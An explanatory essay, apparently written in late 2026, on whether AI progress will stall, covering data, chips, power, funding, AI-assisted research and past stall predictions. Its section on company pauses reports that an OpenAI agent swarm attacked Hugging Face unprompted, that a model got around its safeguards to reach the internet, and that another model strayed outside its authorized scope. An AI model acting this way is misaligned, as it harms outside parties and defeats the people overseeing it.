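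Models can get new training data from problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments in which models attempt such problems. The supply of this data depends on money and on how many kinds of work a program can check, and hardly at all on the size of the web.

Better selection of text has helped too. Patel and Han's experiment, which found a 12.0-fold gain in efficiency from newer text and a 3.7-fold gain from newer model designs, began with a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collection drew on the whole web and used a trained filter to pick pages likely to improve a model. Patel and Han compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. The two gains were largely independent, so we can multiply them:

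12.0 × 3.7 ≈ 44 times less computation in six years, or about 1.9 times less each year

Epoch AI's newsletter gives a rough guess that software progress, including post-training, cuts the computation needed for a given ability about tenfold each year, with a range of 2 to 50 times. Patel and Han's result falls just below that range, but they left out post-training, and their largest run was about two million times smaller than GPT-4's. Poor text does more harm to a small model because it has little capacity, while a large model can still benefit from a lot of mediocre text. Some design changes also matter mainly because they keep very large runs from failing, a benefit that doesn't appear in small runs.

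Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data. They have no particular reason to think it is a poor substitute for human text, but if it is, they expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall, because filtering a fixed collection of text can produce only limited gains.

### Electricity and chips

The Epoch study asked whether the computation in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. That pace would lead to a run of about 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times GPT-4's and about as large a step as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch AI concluded that such a run was likely to be feasible and gave a range for each constraint:

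| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030, as a multiple of GPT-4's |
|---|---|
| Electricity, with training spread across the United States | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 5,000 to 300,000 |
| Data | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Latency | 150,000 to 5 million |

Latency is the delay that arises because signals pass through a model's layers one after another and each batch of text has to wait for the previous one. It limits how much computation a company can do in a training run of fixed length, however many chips it buys. The low ends of the other three ranges are all below 10,000.

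Epoch expected electricity to run short first, and its calculation shows how small the margin is. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 chips, which needed 27 megawatts with their supporting equipment. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch assumed that chips would become four times as efficient, that less precise arithmetic would save another factor of two, and that runs would last three times as long, for a combined saving of 24:

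27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 5,600 megawatts, or nearly 6 gigawatts

Epoch AI estimated that US data center capacity could reach 90 gigawatts by 2030, with about 30 available for AI. If one company had a third of that 30 and put 80 percent of its share into a single training run, the run would have 8 gigawatts. Delays to a few power lines could eliminate any surplus over what the run needs. A company could have new gas or solar plants built, but that takes three to five years. Epoch later put US capacity for AI at about 5 gigawatts, which would have to grow sixfold to reach 30.

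The forecast for chips has held up fairly well so far. Epoch AI's figures imply that the 2030 run would need about 22 million chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100. A company that used a third of its chips for the run would need 67 million in total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, so its fleet would have to grow 2.1 times a year to reach 67 million in five years. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a page that collects its findings up to November 2026, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

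In 2024, the tightest bottlenecks in chip production were advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. A shortage of either can hold back finished chips even when a factory has processors to spare. Neither kept Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, from shipping twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, but one supplier's good quarter is weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

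Growth of 2.5 times a year is still slower than the fourfold growth in training runs. The leading companies can make up the difference for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of all AI computing in 2025. Suppose they started at 25 percent and their use grew fourfold each year:

0.25 × (4 ÷ 2.5)³ ≈ 1.02

They would need slightly more than the world's entire supply after three years, around the end of 2028. Long before that, their growth would have to slow toward the rate at which factories add capacity. That alone would slow progress rather than stop it, with each tenfold increase in training computation taking two and a half years instead of 20 months.

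The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic, predicting that training computation will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. An increase comparable to that of the first six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years. The post predicts a long wait for the most important abilities only if reinforcement learning doesn't produce general new skills and pretraining at the scale of about 2030 isn't enough.

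AI companies already have to divide their chips between serving customers and training new models. Epoch AI estimated in mid-2026 that the number of tokens the world could generate was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. A company short of chips has to turn customers away, raise prices or start a smaller training run. Better use of each chip helps. Epoch found that in a year when raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, though that is still less than half the growth in demand.

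### Who pays for it?

Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its revenue didn't cover its costs in 2025. Its optimistic projection that December was a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI, not counting interest, taxes and the declining value of equipment.

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on November 19, 2026, in the largest stock-market debut in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). At its third-quarter rate of spending, this would pay for about two years of computing. If its spending kept growing fourfold a year, as Epoch says it has been, the money would last slightly less than one year. Revenue will cover part of the cost, but a company whose spending grows this fast has to keep finding much larger sums.

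Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as its test case and concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to progress. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. The capital spending that Epoch tracks came to $156.1 billion in the first quarter, almost exactly the $155.1 billion it had projected in February. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' planned spending for the year at nearly $700 billion and reported that even this wasn't buying enough computing power to meet demand.

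Budgets can't grow like this indefinitely. Five doublings from $1 trillion a year would bring spending to $32 trillion, roughly the annual output of the US economy. Investors could lose confidence much sooner, which can cut off a company's access to new funding within weeks. A power shortage, by contrast, is visible in construction schedules years ahead.

### The price of longer reasoning

Toby Ord argues that each further gain from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning requires multiplying the cost, and that the large boost these two methods recently gave can happen only once.

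An invented example shows why a boost might not be repeatable. Say a company spends 100 units of computation on pretraining and increases its reinforcement learning tenfold at a time, with each step bringing the same gain in ability:

| Reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 9 percent |
| 100 | 200 | 82 percent |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450 percent |

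The first step in scaling up reinforcement learning adds little to the total cost of training because reinforcement learning was such a small part of it. By the third step, the company has to build a computer several times larger. Longer reasoning also gets expensive, and the company pays for it again every time someone asks a question.

Falling costs are the best answer to Ord. If the capacity to run agents keeps growing 4.6-fold a year and the number of tasks stays the same, the industry could use ten times as much computation on each task after about 18 months. OpenAI's steep price cuts in the autumn also suggest that costs are falling. But the number of tasks is growing quickly, and Ord could reply that efficiency gains get harder to find too.

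The Epoch Capabilities Index did jump once with the first reasoning models, as he argues, but it has risen steadily since, with no sign of the fading that his argument implies. Renewed progress in pretraining may have offset weaker gains from reinforcement learning in 2026, and a single index can't separate the two effects.

*Slowdown After 2028* raises a different doubt. It points to signs that reasoning training mostly brings out abilities a model already has from pretraining. If so, reinforcement learning would run out of abilities to bring out unless pretraining kept improving. OpenAI's long run of post-training gains between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 is compatible with this, but it also suggests that there are many such abilities.

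### When companies choose to wait

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. He wanted companies to keep training models but give safety work time to catch up. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four largest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

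Some AI developers had already slowed down. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. In September, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which, according to Reuters, hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

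On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. According to UA.News, smaller research runs continue, and Anthropic will extend the roughly six-week delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

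A six-week delay is too short to detect with the usual measures. With the Epoch Capabilities Index rising 14 points a year, the delay sets it back about 1.6 points, which is less than the error in a single model's score. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the delay makes it about a fifth shorter on a given date. Progress returns to its earlier rate once training resumes.

A law could have a larger effect. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he instead wants laws that would make developers wait, for 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build the next ones, except for safety work. Regulators could also block the training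 or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. He prefers such thresholds to caps on computing power, but doesn't say what the thresholds should be.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki would base common limits partly on loss. He proposes in an essay for OpenAI that developers commit not to pass an agreed level until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. His example of a milestone is a successor to the tools that now monitor a model's written reasoning. He doesn't put a number on the first limit either. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people.

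Companies have trouble slowing down together even when they want to. A cautious company loses ground if others don't join, and NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes OpenAI on the "real competitive cost" of its September pause. If competitors agree to slow down, authorities may treat the agreement as an illegal cartel. That is one reason both companies' proposals need governments, though OpenAI has been vaguer about what it wants governments to do.

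### Restraint or a ceiling?

If companies chose to slow down, the stall would not be evidence that the technology had reached its limit. But outsiders might not be able to tell the difference, and a company whose latest model had disappointed might prefer to say it was delaying the next one out of caution. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制* reports that Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that slowing down also suits AI companies financially, because each stronger model costs far more than the last.

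Outsiders can look for differences like these:

| Evidence | If companies are holding back | If the technology is near a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Results of completed training runs | Loss and capability improve as much as the extra computation predicts | Both fall short of the prediction |
| Unreleased models | Clearly stronger than released ones | About as strong |
| Developers that haven't slowed down | They keep improving and catch up | They level off at a similar height |
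| The months after a pause | Progress resumes at its old pace or faster | Progress stays slow |

In late 2026, the first two rows favor restraint. OpenAI and Anthropic both published falling loss curves within two weeks of Anthropic's announcement. In Anthropic's August risk report, an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview and 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks Anthropic may have withheld Model 2 because it was too capable or dangerous, or because it was a specialized tool for internal work. One model with several possible explanations isn't strong evidence, but it shows that public releases can understate what a company has.

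All of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators, such as METR, work inside each company with an employee's access. They could see whether a company had canceled a promising run or finished a bad one. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them full access, partly to protect trade secrets. Until they do, the third row may be the most useful, because a company that is holding back can't control the results of one that isn't.

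### Which limit comes first?

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists three kinds of change as the most credible reasons for AI to leave its current trend before 2030: shifts in how society directs AI, such as investor sentiment or tight regulation; shortages of chips or energy; and changes in how AI research is done, such as extensive automation, which could speed progress up. The limits below are in order of how soon each could start to slow the leading developers. The dates for funding and reinforcement learning are rough judgments, because nobody has published a good forecast of either.

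| Order | Limit | When it could bind | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate restraint | Since August 2026 | Better safeguards and monitoring |
| 2 | Too few chips for both customers and training | Since 2026 | Higher prices, more efficient software |
| 3 | Cost of reinforcement learning and reasoning | 2027 or soon after | Cheaper computation, better base models |
| 4 | Funding | Whenever investors lose confidence | Revenue, slower expansion |
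| 5 | Electricity, then chips, for the largest runs | 2027 to 2030 | New power plants, training spread over several sites |
| 6 | Human text | 2026 to 2032 | Synthetic data, checked problems, images and video |
| 7 | Latency | After 2030 | New chip networks, larger batches |

Developers could run out of text sooner than electricity, but a text shortage is the less serious obstacle because they already have partial replacements for text and can't train without power. These replacements include generating trillions of synthetic tokens and letting a model attempt millions of problems whose answers can be checked. Both take computation, so a shortage of text makes the shortage of chips and electricity worse.

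## Can AI systems speed up their own development enough to prevent a plateau?

AI systems now do part of the research into how to build equally good models with fewer chips and less text. If each model helps build a better one, progress could continue even when the supply of chips and money grows more slowly. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, and later ones take more work.

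### Two ways the loop can go

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a feedback loop. Better AI raises the output of AI research, and that research raises algorithmic efficiency. Training a model of a given ability then takes less computation, which makes it possible to train better AI. The computation needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

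They estimate that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. This suggests that each doubling of efficiency takes about twice as much research as the one before. Suppose that a company's staff and chips stop growing, and that its first doubling takes six months. Then:

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2 ÷ (growth in research output)

The table shows how many months each doubling takes, depending on how much the better AI from each doubling raises research output.

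| Doubling | AI doesn't help | Output rises 1.5 times | Output rises 2.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 12 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Third | 24 | 10.7 | 3.8 |
| Fourth | 48 | 14.2 | 3.1 |
| Fifth | 96 | 19 | 2.5 |

The dividing line between slowing and accelerating progress is a twofold rise in output, which is just enough to achieve the next doubling. If output rises only 1.5 times, AI helps a great deal, but progress still slows down. If it rises 2.5 times, progress speeds up without new staff or chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

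The growth in the last column can't continue forever, because it would require infinitely many doublings within 30 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that such growth is impossible unless the time for one trip around the loop shrinks rapidly toward zero. The largest training runs take three or four months, so the company in the example would soon have to use smaller, faster ones.

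Preventing a plateau takes much less than self-sustaining acceleration, because real companies keep adding staff and chips. Suppose that any improvement in AI leads, through better research, to a further improvement half as large. That one leads to another half as large again, and the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2. Calling the fraction s the strength of the loop, the general formula is:

pace with AI's help = pace without it ÷ (1 − s)

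A loop with a strength of 0.5 therefore eventually doubles the pace of progress, even though it is too weak to sustain itself. If the strength reaches 1, the sum has no limit and the formula no longer applies. The third and fourth columns of the table correspond to strengths of 0.58 and 1.32.

This also means that fast progress doesn't prove that the feedback loop is strong. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for a virus. Progress can be rapid when the number is below 1, for instance because a company has very productive researchers, and the number can pass 1 before anybody notices an acceleration.

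### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback loop by multiplying three quantities. One is the return to research, which they put at 1 because efficiency and effort have grown at the same rate. Another is the rise in a model's ECI when efficiency improves, about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain, or 4.5 points per doubling. The last is how much research effort grows with each extra ECI point, which almost nobody has measured. The loop would sustain itself if effort grew by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or roughly 15 percent, per point.

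For a rough estimate of the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive by the spring of 2026, while early 2025 studies had found no clear benefit:

ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9 percent per point

strength ≈ 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

The fourfold figure is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and engineers' work is only part of research. If research effort had only doubled, the strength would be 0.28. But 0.56 is an average over 16 points, and the benefit is probably growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the strength over those eight would be 1.13. The estimate is therefore decent evidence that the loop wasn't self-sustaining over the whole period, but much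 weaker evidence about late 2026.

The strength can also fall again. Cunningham and colleagues describe two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the total computing power and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Even if that process came to need no computing power, the total would only fall to 50. Progress would surge and then stall until AI could improve the other process too.

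Computing power for experiments may be a bottleneck of this kind, because researchers have to test an idea to know whether it works. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four AI companies to estimate how easily extra thinking can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive. In a note for METR (2026), two of these researchers also say that there isn't overwhelming evidence for any single bottleneck, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

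### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is already speeding up its own development comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, which ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR published its assessment on November 5. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training computation, staff numbers, internal surveys, and spending on AI agents. They also conducted about 15 interviews. Anthropic refused a few requests and kept some sensitive topics out of the interviews.

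The main finding was the 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's overall judgment allows a wider range. It thinks Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team disagreed to some extent.

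Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, which is not enough to establish a doubling. In the later card for Haiku 5.5, it estimated 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than 1.7 because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three of these, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October.

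METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 percent of it to the use of AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. If that estimate is right, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

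Claude mostly helps people do research and rarely does it alone. Anthropic's staff told METR that fully autonomous work wasn't the main source of the speedup, although METR saw signs that it would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that in METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, staff using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort and partly because one person's speedup doesn't carry over to the whole company. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that staff account for about a third of the cost of developing a model. On the usual economic assumption that an input's share of cost reflects its importance, even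 a true 12-fold gain would raise total research effort only about 2.3 times:

12^(1/3) ≈ 2.3

Code records are harder to inflate than polls, but they have the same problem. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the spring of 2026 as in 2024. In a July note, METR (2026) calculated that this would make a researcher about 2.8 times as productive (8^0.5) if coding used to take half their time and the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

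METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. That would be important evidence against a plateau, but METR isn't confident in the finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. METR also examined only one company, and chips or money could still run short later.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the original report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR admits that the public therefore has to trust METR's judgment more than it should. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argues that competitors could learn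 from the details how to go faster.

There are some reasons to trust METR's judgment. It doesn't accept payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. It has also contradicted Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support the claim that the danger from automated research was very low. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought the public version of the August risk report understated the acceleration.

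### A jump or a steeper slope?

Even if the scores are right, they may not show a lasting speedup. Claude Mythos Preview was the first of a new and stronger family of Anthropic models, and a new family can raise scores once without making later progress faster. Suppose a company's models normally gain 15 points a year, and a new family adds 10 more in the year it arrives. The gain that year is 25 points, about 1.7 times the usual, and then it returns to 15.

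METR rejects the idea that a jump explains everything, and the unreleased models' continued rapid improvement after Mythos supports METR's position. A jump combined with a steeper slope is harder to dismiss. The pseudonymous forum commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's chart in several ways. A jump at Mythos fits the data quite well if the slope afterward is 1.63 times the earlier one. If the slope changes ten weeks after the first version of Mythos, to allow time for the model to affect research, the ratio is 1.69. These are one person's fits to a handful of points, but they show that the data are consistent with a smaller acceleration than METR's main figure.

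dprkay ends up fairly close to METR, guessing that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. The commenter is less sure about the cause. METR's report quotes 11 Anthropic researchers, and two of them brought up hiring. One ranked it first among the causes, and the other put it in the top two. A third researcher's favored explanation was something other than AI, and Anthropic redacted it.

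METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration is the company catching up. The record score across the industry has risen at a steady pace since the first reasoning models, which fits that explanation. But that score comes from released models, so it would miss any acceleration in unreleased ones. METR also notes that its figure may be too high because the index favors tasks that are easy to check.

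### Naam and the billion agents

Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve AI, but thinks that returns diminish at every step. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

His most striking evidence comes from OpenAI, where researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If this followed a power law, in which output grows as input raised to a fixed power, the power would be:

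ln 1.6 ÷ ln 124 ≈ 0.1

At that rate, doubling the number of experiments would take about a thousand times as many tokens. The figures show that token counts are a misleading measure of progress. They are weaker evidence about the value of the research, because a company short of chips can't run many more experiments, however good its agents are. Better agents might instead choose more useful experiments or analyze the results more carefully, and a count of experiments would miss those improvements.

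Naam's second argument is that running many agents at once finishes separate jobs faster but does little to help the group solve harder problems. He thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams working on hard problems points to logarithmic returns or worse. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents brings the same gain. If that gain is five points on some test, 100 agents score 10 points more than one agent, and a billion agents score only 45 points more.

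Models that predict an intelligence explosion usually assume far better returns. Naam cites one in which twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, and another in which doubling research labor makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. In that simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years. Such results depend heavily on how much the extra researchers are assumed to contribute, so Naam is right to ask for measurements.

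But his argument about parallel agents applies best to a single hard problem. AI development also includes thousands of smaller jobs, such as filtering text, building practice environments and speeding up code, many of which can run in parallel. OpenAI's use of 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't show how much the extra agents helped, because nobody has reported how far 100 would have got. The loop also makes each generation of agents more capable than the last, so weak returns from adding copies of today's model wouldn't by themselves stop it.

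The three estimates appear closer when they are all put into the earlier formula. Naam uses the model from Cunningham and colleagues, so a loop that is five to ten times too weak should have a strength of 0.1 to 0.2.

| Estimate | Strength of the loop | Pace compared with no help from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Naam | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.1 to 1.25 times |
| METR, if AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration | 0.4 | 1.7 times |
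| Cunningham and colleagues, rough calibration | 0.56 | 2.3 times |

None of these loops sustains itself. METR's wider range, from 1.3 to 3 times, corresponds to strengths of about 0.2 to 0.6, so its low end is close to Naam's high end. But the formula assumes that the loop has had time to take full effect. If the loop has strengthened recently, METR's scores would reflect only part of its effect, and its present strength could be higher.

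A loop as strong as METR's could offset a large slowdown in the growth of outside inputs. If training computation grew by a factor of 2.5 a year instead of 4, its growth rate would fall by about a third. If all the other outside inputs slowed in the same proportion, progress would still be about 1.1 times as fast as it was before AI helped (1.7 × 0.66). With a loop as strong as Naam's, it would be only 0.7 to 0.8 times as fast. Neither loop would keep progress steady for long if staff, chips and data stopped growing.

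### Measurements that could settle it

More scores would help distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting change in the rate of progress. dprkay estimates that METR's recent trend equals about 29 points a year on Anthropic's index, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If Mythos was only a jump, new models should fall behind the faster trend by a noticeable seven points in six months. A slope of 1.6 or 1.7 times the old one would differ from METR's by only three or four points a year, which could take more than a year to detect. Anthropic has also postponed its next pretraining run, which makes results from the coming months harder to interpret.

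An experiment could measure how much of the change AI caused, which scores can't do. A company could randomly assign its research teams a newer or an older model, give them the same number of chips, and compare their results after a few months. If the newer model were one ECI point better and its teams achieved 15 percent more, the loop would be at the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. A gain of only two or three percent would support Naam. A difference that small is hard to detect, so the company would do better to compare models ten points apart. Giving some teams ten times as many agents, but the same number of chips for experiments, would test his claim about running agents in parallel.

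Companies could publish an indicator that is easier to produce, the share of research spending that goes to running AI agents. According to earlier studies used by Cunningham and colleagues, one more ECI point raises AI's contribution as much as running 15 to 30 percent more agents would. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, multiplying that percentage by the agents' share of spending gives the growth in research effort per point. For that growth to reach 15 percent, agents would have to account for about half of all research spending if the 30 percent figure is right, and essentially all of it if the 15 percent figure is.

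Outsiders don't know that share. OpenAI said in July that the part of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so it began at 1 percent or less, but the growth figure doesn't show where it ended. McCandlish promised in November that Anthropic would publish, "in the coming weeks", its own analysis of how fast its AI was progressing. That analysis would be much more useful if it included spending on agents and the effect of hiring, because both would help show how much of the acceleration came from AI.

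## How have earlier predictions of a stall fared?

People have predicted for more than a decade that AI is about to stall, and we can now check several of those predictions. Their record gives some idea of which kinds of prediction to trust. Forecasters often claim in the same article that a method will soon stop improving and that it will never reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), however much it improves. These claims have to be judged separately, because higher test scores can refute the first but not the second.

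Many people deny that AI progress is stalling but doubt that language models will lead to AGI. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, argued against that summer's pessimism about AI progress. A commenter, Thane Ruthenis, replied that the rapid progress was "indisputable" but that he was surer than ever that language models wouldn't scale to AGI.

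### Gary Marcus and the wall

Marcus has warned of a wall for longer than almost anyone. He wrote in a 2018 paper that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, "may well be approaching a wall" and that he had anticipated this in 2012. MIT Technology Review's *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype* (2018) reported his fear that overselling deep learning could bring another AI winter, a period when disappointed backers cut funding, but none had come by late 2026.

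Marcus's best-known prediction of a stall is in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), which is more carefully worded than its title. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and that the field was "perhaps" near a point of diminishing returns. He cited research on models larger than GPT-3 in which extra size helped less with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also argued that scaling laws are only observations that might stop holding, and that predicting words better isn't the same as understanding them.

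Marcus's prediction of diminishing returns is trivially right about the loss in the scaling formula, where returns diminish from the start. If he meant that models would soon stop getting much more capable, he was wrong. GPT-4 came out a year later, and the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 41 points since then. Reasoning, one of the abilities he thought was faltering, has improved greatly.

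But much of that improvement came from reinforcement learning and written reasoning, while Marcus was writing about making models like GPT-3 larger. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved for almost three years after GPT-4, so his doubts about size alone seem to have held up better than the claim in his title. He was also right to worry about truthfulness, since models still invent facts.

Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. The essay does make that argument, and nobody has refuted it. But it also suggests that limits were close in 2022, which is the claim we can test against later progress.

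Some of Marcus's reasons have held up less well than his conclusion. In a 2021 competition, a program built from explicit rules easily beat the best neural networks at NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time. Marcus took this as evidence that neural networks struggle when they can't rely on familiar examples, and he recommended combining them with rule-based software. GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

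He can fairly reply that many modern systems are hybrids, because they run code and check proofs in Lean. Those tools account for some of the progress but probably not most of it. Longer reasoning alone raised gpt-oss-120b's score in contest mathematics much more than adding tools on top of it did.

He also published examples of AI failures that anyone could check. In one, he and computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who absentmindedly pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by saying that the person drank it and died. Changing the drinks would make this a better test of a current chatbot, because the original has been online for years and may be in its training data.

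### After GPT-5

OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 disappointed many people. In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford called the model a small step for intelligence. He wrote that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had far surpassed their predecessors, and he thought only the reasoning models o1 and o3 had shocked people in the same way since.

GPT-5's gain on the index was in line with the steady trend. Part of the disappointment probably came from how often companies were releasing models. If models improve by 14 points a year, a company that waits two years between releases offers customers a 28-point gain, while one that releases a model every four months offers less than five points each time. The second company seems to be slowing down even though both improve at the same rate.

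A developer may also have goals other than a record score. A reader of Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) suggested that OpenAI wanted a model that was cheap to run. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the post, replied that he was mainly reacting to the whole of 2025 and that GPT-5 was only the occasion for writing.

Users still give new models mixed reviews. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz concluded in December 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and he kept mostly using Claude Opus 5.5. One person's experience of one release is poor evidence about the whole field.

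### What higher scores can't refute

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that an age of scaling had begun in 2020 and was giving way to an age of research. Many people took this as a prediction of a stall. Sutskever corrected them on social media a few days later, writing that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and wouldn't stall, but that something important would still be missing.

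Progress continued, as Sutskever expected. It's harder to say whether research had replaced scaling. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly about three months later. If gw's account of a research backlog is correct, Sutskever was right about the importance of research but too quick to declare the age of scaling over.

In September 2026, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2025 Landscape Report* (2025) cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

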